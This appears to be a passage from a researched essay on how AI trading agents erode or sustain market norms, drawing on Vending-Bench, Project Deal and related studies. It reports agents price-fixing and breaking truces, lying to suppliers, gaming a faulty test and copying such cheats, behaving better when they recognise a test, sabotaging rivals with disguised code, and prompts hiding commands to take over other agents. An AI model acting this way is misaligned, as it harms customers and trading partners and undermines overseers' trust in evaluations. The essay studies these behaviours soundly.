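In a vending-machine game in July 2026, one model proposed such an agreement and then broke it. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) describes the game, played by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*. Each model knew that the others were models but saw only human names. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

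Suppose tourists buy 90 bottles a day from the cheapest machine and split evenly between machines when prices are equal. At $2.15, each of the three sellers earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day. A seller who cuts the price by one cent earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 a day until the others notice. In the simulation, Opus 5 soon matched the lower price, and GPT-5.6 Sol complained to management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified. Management always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act, and it never intervened.

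TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke eleven truces across all runs, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. That count is a poor measure of harm because customers gain when a seller breaks a promise to fix prices. The same is true of the bid-rigging rings that Granovetter warned about. Other conduct by Opus 5 is harder to excuse. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. It recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, yet later proposed price floors and dividing up products between sellers. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, it also became a wholesaler and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

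The table compares six models that Andon Labs tested between July and September 2026. The balances are averages from runs without competitors.

| Model | Balance after a year | Lies to suppliers | Price-fixing with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Proposed or joined in all six games |
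| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | None found | Proposed a price floor, then undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | Rejected it about thirty times |

The model that earned the most never lied, so high profits in this simulation do not require lying. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports an earlier case in which GPT-5.5 used honest tactics and beat a Claude model that lied to suppliers and denied refunds, although the source for this is Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, which formed fewer cartels and made less money than its predecessors. These models differ in many other skills, so neither comparison shows how honesty itself affects profit.

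### Training an agent on its sales

The Vending-Bench models received their goal as a written instruction after training. Training a model directly on a commercial goal could change its behaviour more deeply. Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

In El and Zou's sales task, competing models each wrote a pitch from a product's description, and customers simulated by GPT-4o mini chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning pitches. A second method added training to predict what customers would say about each pitch. In the result that El and Zou highlight, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. (If 100 in every 1,000 pitches had misrepresented the product before training, about 114 would afterwards.) In a simulated election, training on votes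 raised a candidate's vote share by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. Deception increased even though the models were instructed to stick to the facts.

The training reinforced whichever pitches customers found persuasive, including some that were persuasive because they were false, although nobody had designed it to reward lying. This is another instance of Holmström and Milgrom's multitask problem, with sales as the measured task and accuracy as the unmeasured one.

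The simulated customers never received the product, so they could not return it, leave a bad review or buy elsewhere next time. Those reactions would have made some of the lies unprofitable. A firm that trained its agent on a year's sales net of refunds might see less deception than El and Zou did, at least about defects that customers can recognise. Both models are also far weaker than current ones.

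### High prices without an agreement

Pricing agents can harm customers without sending each other messages. The standard demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. They had simple programs repeatedly set prices against each other. Each program kept a running estimate of the profit each possible price would bring, given the previous round's prices, and mostly chose the price with the highest estimate.

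After hundreds of thousands of rounds, two competing programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over a competitive market. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The threat of future loss in effect kept their prices high without any agreement, just as it keeps the bakery honest. Critics could reply that real markets change too quickly for such slow learning.

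Language models can keep prices high without long training in pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave GPT-4 a product to price, the market's recent history and the model's own notes from earlier rounds. They told it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention colluding. Within a few hundred rounds, pairs of these agents were charging well above the competitive price.

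Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that both told the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The first added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the second that undercutting its competitor would usually sell more units. Both sets led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones, and agents that received it wrote more often about avoiding a price war. A shop owner could easily choose either sentence without realising that it would affect what her customers paid.

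GPT-4 is now old, but a 2026 study by Deshpande and Jacobson also found tendencies towards unspoken collusion when language models chose how much to produce (cited in Erlei and Meub, 2026, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*). The landlords who used RealPage shared private data, whereas GPT-4 in Fish and colleagues' experiment needed only to see past prices to collude. GPT-4 broke no promise and told no lie. The informal norm at stake is that competitors compete, and customers cannot see whether two shops with equal prices are competing.

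### Sellers who know more than buyers

A car owner often cannot tell whether a repair was necessary, even after paying for it. Economists call such services credence goods, because the buyer has to take the seller's word. Erlei and Meub built such a market with copies of GPT-5.1 as the four sellers and four buyers.

Half of the buyers' problems are small and half are big. A cheap repair costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A working repair is worth 10 to the buyer. A selfish seller always does the cheap repair and charges for the expensive one. A buyer who expects this has an even chance of a working repair, which is worth 5 to her on average. Staying at home would give her 1.6, so she will pay at most 3 if prices are whole numbers. At that price she gains 2 on average and the seller gains 1, for a total of 12 across the market.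 If sellers were honest and charged 3 for the cheap repair and 7 for the expensive one, the average buyer would gain 5 and the average seller 1, for a total of 24, twice as much.

Erlei and Meub gave the agents one of four goals:

- no goal at all
- their own profit
- a dislike of unequal outcomes
- the greatest total benefit for everyone

In one-off encounters, the market mostly collapsed because buyers stayed away. It worked when the rules forced sellers to fix the problem, or when sellers aimed to maximise total benefit, though those sellers attracted buyers by charging ruinously low prices. Sellers given no goal tried to cheat whenever they could, as did sellers told to pursue their own profit. Sellers that aimed to limit inequality or maximise total benefit almost never cheated.

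When the same agents traded for 16 rounds, most buyers entered the market because competition drove prices down, but the cheating continued. In some versions, buyers could verify which repair a seller had carried out. They should then have compared the seller's profit on each repair, but the GPT-5.1 buyers looked mainly at how low the prices were. A seller who charges 3 for the cheap repair and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 either way, so he has no reason to choose the wrong one. If he charges 3 and 9, he earns 1 on the cheap repair and 3 on the expensive one, so he will recommend the expensive one to everybody. Letting buyers recognise individual sellers had only small and mixed effects on honesty, whereas verification and reputation had helped more reliably in earlier experiments with people. However, the AI buyers were more willing to trade than the human buyers had been.

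### Paying for something only one buyer wants

Once the box supplier has paid for a cutting tool that fits only the bakery's cake boxes, the bakery can offer him almost nothing extra, because no other customer needs the tool. Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how current models handle it.

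In their game, a seller can spend 8 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from 10 to 22. The buyer then names a price, and the seller accepts or refuses. One version adds a contract under which the buyer can either pay 15 or not buy. The buyer will pay 15 only if the seller has adapted the product, so adapting earns the seller 15 − 8 = 7. In another version, the buyer can ignore the agreed price and make a new offer. A selfish buyer would then offer almost nothing, so in theory the contract gives the seller no protection.

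Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played both roles and were told to maximise their own principal's profit. The table compares their behaviour with that of the people in an earlier laboratory experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz.

| Contract | People: seller adapted | AI agents: seller adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Buyer may purchase at 15 or make a new offer | 67.2% | 0% |
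| Buyer may purchase at 15 or not at all | 90.9% | 100% |
| Sale at 15 whatever the seller does | 23.4% | 0%, because every buyer refused to sign |

Many people still valued a contract that the buyer could legally ignore. Hoppe and Schmitz think the price named in it changed what each side felt entitled to. The AI agents treated such a contract as worthless. When Yao and colleagues asked new AI buyers what they would pay for an adapted product worth 22 to them, the buyers offered at most 1, so the sellers were right not to trust them. The agents reasoned correctly in these games, but in every trade they gave up a gain of 4 that people often achieved.

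The result hardly changed when Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit, removed the sentence saying that the deal would happen only once, or described the rules in plain language without payoff formulas. A third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved the same way. Across all the games in which theory predicts no investment, only two of 5,194 sellers adapted the product.

In theory, even agents like these could make the trade work if they dealt with each other repeatedly. Any price between 8 and 12 leaves both sides better off than no adaptation. Suppose the buyer promises to pay 10 each month for a newly adapted product. Keeping the promise earns the buyer 22 − 10 = 12 a month, compared with 10 if the seller stops adapting and again accepts almost nothing. Breaking it once saves the buyer 10 but then costs 2 in every later month. With δ = 0.9, that future loss is worth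 9 × 2 = 18, which is more than the 10 saved, so the buyer does better by keeping the promise. Yao and colleagues tested only single deals, so their results don't show whether current agents would arrive at such a promise.

### Promises in repeated games

Agents sometimes learn to keep their word over several rounds. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote down a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted, but it was free to do something other than what it had announced. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

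How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, but did so 61.9% of the time in a game where one player had to make a sacrifice for the group. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%. In the games with the most broken promises, the model had already described the deception in its private plan in more than 90% of cases.

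Experience reduced lying in some games, though not for every model. In one game, players split a restaurant bill, so each has a reason to order the expensive meal. Opus 4.6 always broke its word in the first round, but did so only 6% of the time in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 kept breaking its word in at least nine rounds out of ten. In the game where someone had to take a loss for the group, the rate at which GPT-5.2 broke its word rose from 10% to more than a third, as it learned to leave the loss to others.

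Some broken announcements helped the whole group. Llama 4 Maverick usually announced that it would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. In groups that mixed models, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. So when a supplier's agent writes "we will hold that price for you", the bakery's agent may need to know which model wrote it to judge whether it is a commitment.

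### Sixty-nine colleagues and a used snowboard

Agents behaved much better in a market with real goods and no instruction to maximise profit. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then traded on the company's messaging system, with no human involvement once the market had opened. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, though one agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

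Anthropic ran four versions of the market, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two of them, it randomly assigned each participant's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about a fifth of the median price of $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. One Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

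On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who cannot tell that their agent is getting them worse terms have no reason to complain, so complaints will not restrain the other side. Reciprocity therefore protects them only weakly, even if everyone has a strong sense of fairness.

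Some participants asked their agents to be kind and others asked them to be tough, including one who told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on selling prices. They also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or the price buyers paid.

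The participants were volunteers from one company who would see each other at work the next day, and every agent was a Claude model. Anthropic did not make the market very competitive. Even so, one agent made up a busy life and a new home while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with a dog. It had nothing to gain from this, and Anthropic suspects the model was imitating how people write online.

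### Friendly bargaining that pays

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which warm agents also did well. Entrants who were trying to win wrote prompts for AI negotiators, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warmer agents did better on every main measure, including how often they reached a deal and how much value they obtained. Agents that expressed gratitude and asked questions did especially well.

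Dominant agents were particularly good at claiming a large share of the value being negotiated, but they also tended to have longer exchanges, which more often ended without a deal. An owner who judges her agent only by the average price in completed deals might choose a dominant one and overlook the deals it lost. Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random, so skilled entrants may simply have written warmer prompts. Some entrants also tried tricks aimed at software, such as hiding commands in their messages to take control of the other agent.

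Erlei and Meub describe another study, by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people instructed language models to negotiate for them. The agents often settled on an even split, as people do, but their results varied more than those of people negotiating for themselves. The personality of the person instructing an agent also influenced how it behaved.

### Whether the instructions are to blame

The hold-up game and the repair market suggest that an owner cannot prevent bad conduct by leaving the word "maximise" out of her agent's instructions. In both, agents without a profit instruction behaved almost exactly like agents with one. They could see the payoffs, and may have assumed that the purpose of the game was to earn more. Sellers in the repair market did change their conduct when they were instructed to care about the other side. In the pricing experiment, however, a small change in how the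 agents thought about profit had a clear effect.

Instructions also cannot explain why models behave differently in Vending-Bench, where every model pursues the same score. The more likely cause is how developers train them, and newer models have not behaved steadily better. Andon Labs found no lies from Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the newer Claude Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about a rival quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. By September, Opus 5.5 no longer formed cartels but still lied to suppliers. OpenAI's models have not improved steadily either, since GPT-6 Sol is the first of them that Andon Labs has caught lying to suppliers.

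Competition gives agents somebody to collude with, and the threat of shutdown may make them more ruthless. But agents can lie without competitors, as Opus 5.5 did when it invented its purchase history while running the only machine in the simulation. In Project Deal, agents sometimes bid against each other for the same item, but there were no reported attempts to fix prices. Isolating the effect of competition would require running the Arena with and without the shutdown threat, using the same models.

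More capable agents are not reliably more or less honest. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol earned similar amounts, but only Sol lied. In Project Deal, more capable agents did have an advantage over weaker ones. Capability may also help an agent foresee that its partner will let it down, as the sellers in the hold-up game did, and so keep it from taking a risk that would often have paid off with a person.

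### Agents that think they are in a test

A model may break norms in a simulation because it believes that nobody will be hurt, much as honest people bluff at poker. Vending-Bench results would then overestimate how often it would break norms in real trade. But they would underestimate this if the model behaves better than usual because it believes that somebody is watching, which is also possible.

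*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper describing it. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions, and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and came twelfth. Some of its suspicion was reasonable, since the benchmark includes dishonest suppliers, but a trader who expects everyone to cheat also gives up the gains from good trading relationships.

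*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment with tasks that tempt a model to take forbidden shortcuts. When peralice added one sentence telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the tasks did not involve trade. If a buying agent reacted the same way, a clean record in a test it had recognised would be weak evidence of how it would treat a real supplier.

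In its own audits, Anthropic also found signs that evaluation awareness had influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), who cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model's conduct better or worse.

Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. TechFeed reports that when Anthropic released Opus 5, the company's audits found that it had the lowest rate of deception of its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published its account of broken truces and invented quotes. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that people can tell a video game from real life, but that nobody has established whether AI models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably.

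Andon Labs has since moved part of its testing into the real economy with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models think up their own businesses and compete for profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. All fifteen businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but lost the least, an average of $89, partly because it spent little on advertising. Fable 5.2's businesses made eleven sales and Gemini 4 Neon's made one, so very few customers could find out whether the agents would honour a refund.

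## How norm-breaking spreads through a market, and when it stops

The third claim of the erosion hypothesis is that when a few AI agents break a trade's norms, other traders change their behavior too. If they didn't, the market would only have gained a few bad traders. The claim is worth taking seriously because many people keep a norm only while enough others keep it.

Conditional cooperation is the tendency to cooperate more when others do. Economists usually measure it with a game in which each member of a group can keep her money or put some of it into a common fund that benefits everyone. In the standard test, each player states how much she would give at each average amount the others might give. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pools 17 repetitions of this test, with more than 7,000 observations. Most often, people gave more when others gave more. Free-riding was also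 common, and hardly anyone gave a substantial amount regardless of what others did.

Cooperation that depends on others cooperating is fragile. Suppose everyone gives 10 in the first round and, in each later round, gives 80% of what the others gave in the round before. Contributions fall to 8, then 6.4, and by the sixth round to 3.3, even though nobody set out to exploit anyone. People's willingness to reciprocate can also change. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) found that a significant share of conditional cooperators became players who never cooperated, while the reverse rarely happened.

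*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, as its title suggests, attributes the decline more to players learning what pays than to their disappointment with others. In the box trade, the two explanations would look much alike. A supplier who sees rivals get away with thinner cardboard may feel like a fool for using the proper kind, or may simply learn that thin cardboard is profitable.

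### Thresholds

Seven years before his essay on embeddedness, Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, worked out how such choices add up in a crowd. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must do something before she does it too. If r(t) is the share who have done it by step t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)].

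The spread stops when a step adds nobody new.

Suppose 100 traders share a norm against making false damage claims. Ten will abandon it once 5 traders have, 20 once 15 have, 30 once 35 have, and the most loyal 40 only once 65 have. If 4 of the most loyal group are replaced with agents that ignore the norm whatever anyone else does, nobody follows them, because even the least loyal traders wait until 5 have abandoned it. If 5 are replaced, the first 10 traders abandon the norm too, which makes 15 in all. That is enough for the next 20, and so on until all 100 ignore it.

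| Change to the market | Traders ignoring the norm, step by step |
|---|---|
| 4 agents that ignore the norm | 4 |
| 5 such agents | 5, 15, 35, 65, 100 |
| 5 such agents, with a threshold of 16 for the second group | 5, 15 |
| 5 such agents, plus 1 agent that always keeps the norm in place of one of the first ten traders | 5, 14 |

In the last row, a single reliable agent keeps 85 other traders from giving up the norm. Agents can therefore stop the spread of norm-breaking as well as start it, and their effect depends on whom they replace.

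Removing the five bad agents would not restore the norm. The other 95 traders would still be ignoring it, and seeing 65 others ignore it is enough for any of them to do the same. About 30 traders would have to return to the norm at once before anyone else followed. This assumes that people return at the same threshold at which they left. Late pick-ups at the Haifa day-care centres likewise stayed high after the fine ended.

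The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured such thresholds in a real trade. Granovetter stressed how much the outcome depends on the exact distribution of thresholds. In one of his examples, the average threshold in a crowd of 100 is 25. If the standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about six people riot, and if it is slightly higher, nearly everyone does. So if a survey showed that box traders are loyal on average, we would still know little about how close they are to giving up.

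Personal ties also affect whether someone joins in. Granovetter imagines a man with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 are rioting, so he stays out. But if 15 of his 20 friends are among the rioters and he counts each friend twice, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. With only 5 friends among the 48, he would perceive 44% and stay out. A supplier whose regular customers are honest may likewise keep packing carefully in a market where many buyers cheat. If agents break up his regular trade into single sales to strangers, he loses the reassurance those customers gave him.

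Traders also react only to what they know about. If only the supplier who pays a false claim knows about it, it gives other buyers no example to follow. Fast reports that help suppliers avoid a cheat would also show every buyer how many cheats there are.

### Cheating passed from agent to agent

An experiment with agents writing software comes close to measuring thresholds. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave more than 20,000 agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited writing code merely to satisfy a test and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents working in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, which usually labelled each piece accepted or rejected. The labels were automatic, so code that cheated to pass the faulty test counted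 as accepted.

In teams of GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in view:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In Granovetter's terms, about 17% of the Terra agents had a threshold of zero, meaning they would cheat without seeing anyone else do it. Another 41% had a threshold of one, meaning they would cheat after seeing one other agent do it, and about a third would not cheat even after seeing three others do it. Luna's high starting rate probably has an ordinary cause. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents who had an empty record and were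 not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. In all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. Such an agent could serve as the reliable trader in the table of thresholds. But the same model lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench, so refusing to copy a cheat at programming evidently doesn't guarantee honesty in bargaining.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after it was planted to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

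Warnings worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Even after an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. In a market, paying a false damage claim amounts to accepting a cheat. A supplier who pays one to avoid an argument may unknowingly encourage other buyers' agents to cheat, if they can see that the claim worked.

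The habit of cheating did not always last. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% for those that hadn't). This difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. A firm that regularly restarted its agent might therefore limit the spread, but the agent would lose the memory that relationships need.

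Cheating probably spread more easily in programming than it would in trade. No honest solution could pass the faulty test, whereas an honest buyer can still get boxes. Teammates could also copy the cheat's method, while competing firms have no reason to share theirs. Finally, no one lost money or stopped dealing with the cheats, as they might in trade.

### Customs that agents make themselves

Agents can form new norms as well as pick up or drop existing ones. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), an early version of a paper in *Science Advances*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired language models at random to play a naming game. Each agent picked a letter and won 100 points if its partner had picked the same one, or lost 50 if not. The agents remembered only their last five meetings and did not know they belonged to a larger group. Groups of 24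 still settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds, and so did groups of 200.

Groups of agents could favour one letter even when their members did not. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M over Q 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. By its third meeting, it picked M 56.3% of the time, because its reaction to the same mixture of successes and failures depended slightly on which letter had succeeded. Further meetings reinforced the difference, which a developer would have missed by testing each agent alone.

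Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. Groups gave up their convention when these agents made up between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In similar experiments with people, the figure was about 25%. The models are now old, and no money depends on the choice of letter, unlike a custom about who pays for crushed boxes. But box-buying agents could form a convention in the same way about whether a delivery two days after the due date counts as late, and suppliers would have to accept it. In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Baronchelli, one of the researchers, points out that nobody has authorised the terms that come to prevail across all the agents' bargains, even though each owner has authorised her own agent's.

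How firmly a group holds on to a custom depends on two quantities in the model of De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They told language models how many others held each of two opinions and asked them to choose. The chance of choosing the first was close to

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here m is the lead of the first opinion, from −1 (nobody holds it) to 1 (everybody does). β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h how strongly they favour the first opinion anyway. (The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.)

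Suppose the first opinion is "keep the norm", β is 2, and 90% of agents are ignoring the norm, so m = −0.8. With a weak preference for the norm (h = 0.1), about 94% ignore it after everyone has reconsidered once, and the share then settles near 96%. With a stronger preference (h = 0.6), the share ignoring it falls to 69% after the first round, 29% after the second, and 2% after the third. Agents that care enough about a norm can restore it even when most of them start out ignoring it and they tend to follow the crowd.

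De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them. On a contested question about gender, 35 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion, and it stayed changed after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 had no lasting effect. They call a group "misaligned" when it settles against its usual preference, whether or not that outcome is harmful. The agents also gave up nothing by changing their minds, so the results may not apply to norms that cost money to keep.

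### Agents that all move at once

People differ in how many others must drop a norm before they do, but copies of one model may all have nearly the same threshold. Suppose 50 of 100 traders use the same model, and it drops a norm once 20 other traders have. All 50 still follow the norm when 19 others have dropped it, but when a 20th does, all 50 drop it too and the total jumps to 70.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that its Claude models move together like this. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents playing the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with a chance to talk. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their earnings. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. Each began submitting requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4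 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different histories and come from different developers.

Agents sometimes made peace after breaking norms. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They mistook the resulting clashes for sabotage and retaliated by locking each other out and disguising malicious code as a rival's. In most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. In these truces, agents often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. They could see each other's work and leave messages, which traders' agents could also do if somebody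 gave them a channel for complaints.

### Whether markets themselves wear morals down

The best-known experiment on how trade affects character is Falk and Szech (2013), *Morals and Markets*, in which people in Bonn chose between money and the life of a laboratory mouse. Some decided alone whether to take €10 and let the mouse die. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of those deciding alone, 45.9% took the money. In the bargaining version, 72.2% were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

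Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, thought the labels were reversed. Shoppers mostly face a fixed price and decide alone, as the people in the first version did, while bargaining over a known sum is unusual. They also compared the share of mice killed and found almost no difference (45.9% in the first version and 47.7% with bargaining). Falk and Szech had argued that far fewer mice should have died with bargaining, because both people must consent, and 0.459 × 0.459 is only 21%. Breyer and Weimann replied that a pair can also agree on €5 and €15, so one of them can hold out for more than €10. That makes 21% too low a benchmark, but they did not calculate a better one.

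A more damaging criticism is that those deciding alone chose once, while the pairs bargained ten times. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) varied repetition and bargaining separately. Its 604 participants in Zurich could share 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters give 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient. Repeating the decision made people less generous, but bargaining in a market did not. Some of the difference may come from the main measure in both studies, which used the lowest price a person accepted in any round. Someone with a 90% chance of refusing a low price in each round has only a 35% chance of refusing it in all ten.

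If people break norms because they are tempted repeatedly, AI agents might help. A buyer who decides every week whether to press a struggling supplier may eventually give in. An owner who sets her agent's policy once faces that decision only once, though she also has fewer chances to reconsider a harsh policy.

### Why market societies may be fairer

Comparisons between societies mostly link markets to fairer behaviour. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, had people in 15 populations around the world divide money with strangers. They measured market integration by the share of food that households bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. People in more integrated populations made more equal offers. As Bartling and colleagues note, this evidence is correlational. Fair-minded people may find it easier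 to build markets in the first place.

Benjamin Enke's *Market Exposure and Human Morality* (2023) uses the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups to try to separate cause from effect. Groups that used money and traded with other communities told more stories about trust, helpfulness and guilt, and had a morality that applied more equally to outsiders. The pattern also appeared when Enke used closeness to old trade routes to predict which groups had markets. He calls the causal evidence tentative, and folklore records what people admired rather than how they behaved.

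A common explanation is that markets bring people into repeated contact with strangers whose conduct they can judge. A trader learns that most strangers keep their word and that traders who treat customers fairly get more business, and eventually acts fairly by habit.

An AI agent could weaken this at several points. If the agent deals with new suppliers for the bakery's owner, she learns little about whether strangers can be trusted. The agent may learn this instead, but only if it keeps records, and what it learns doesn't shape her character. She is also less likely to hear that a supplier found her unfair. Most people in Project Deal could not tell that a weaker agent was getting them worse terms, so they could not judge the other side's conduct.

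On the other hand, agents could bring people into contact with strangers they would never otherwise deal with. A baker who has only ever bought from her cousin might let an agent find a supplier in another country. If the boxes arrive intact every month, she has learned something about strangers without meeting one. We can't tell from Enke's measure of markets whether that is enough, because all the trade in his data took place between people. The changes he and Henrich describe probably took generations, so if manners stayed the same for a few years after agents arrived, that would be weak evidence that nothing had changed.

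### Norms that deserve to erode

Everything said so far about thresholds also applies to bad norms. A price-fixing agreement is a norm among sellers, and it collapses when enough of them undercut it. In the vending-machine game, customers gained when GPT-5.6 Sol broke the truce it had proposed. An agent also breaks a norm when it ignores the custom of giving orders to the buyer's old school friends, or of never buying from a certain ethnic group, and the more traders do the same, the better.

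Asking whom a norm harms helps to tell the cases apart. When a supplier replaces a bakery's crushed boxes without argument, both gain over time and nobody else loses. When bidders take turns winning contracts, they gain at their customers' expense. Many norms do some of each. Loyalty to an old supplier, for example, makes rush orders possible but also keeps out a newcomer with better boxes.

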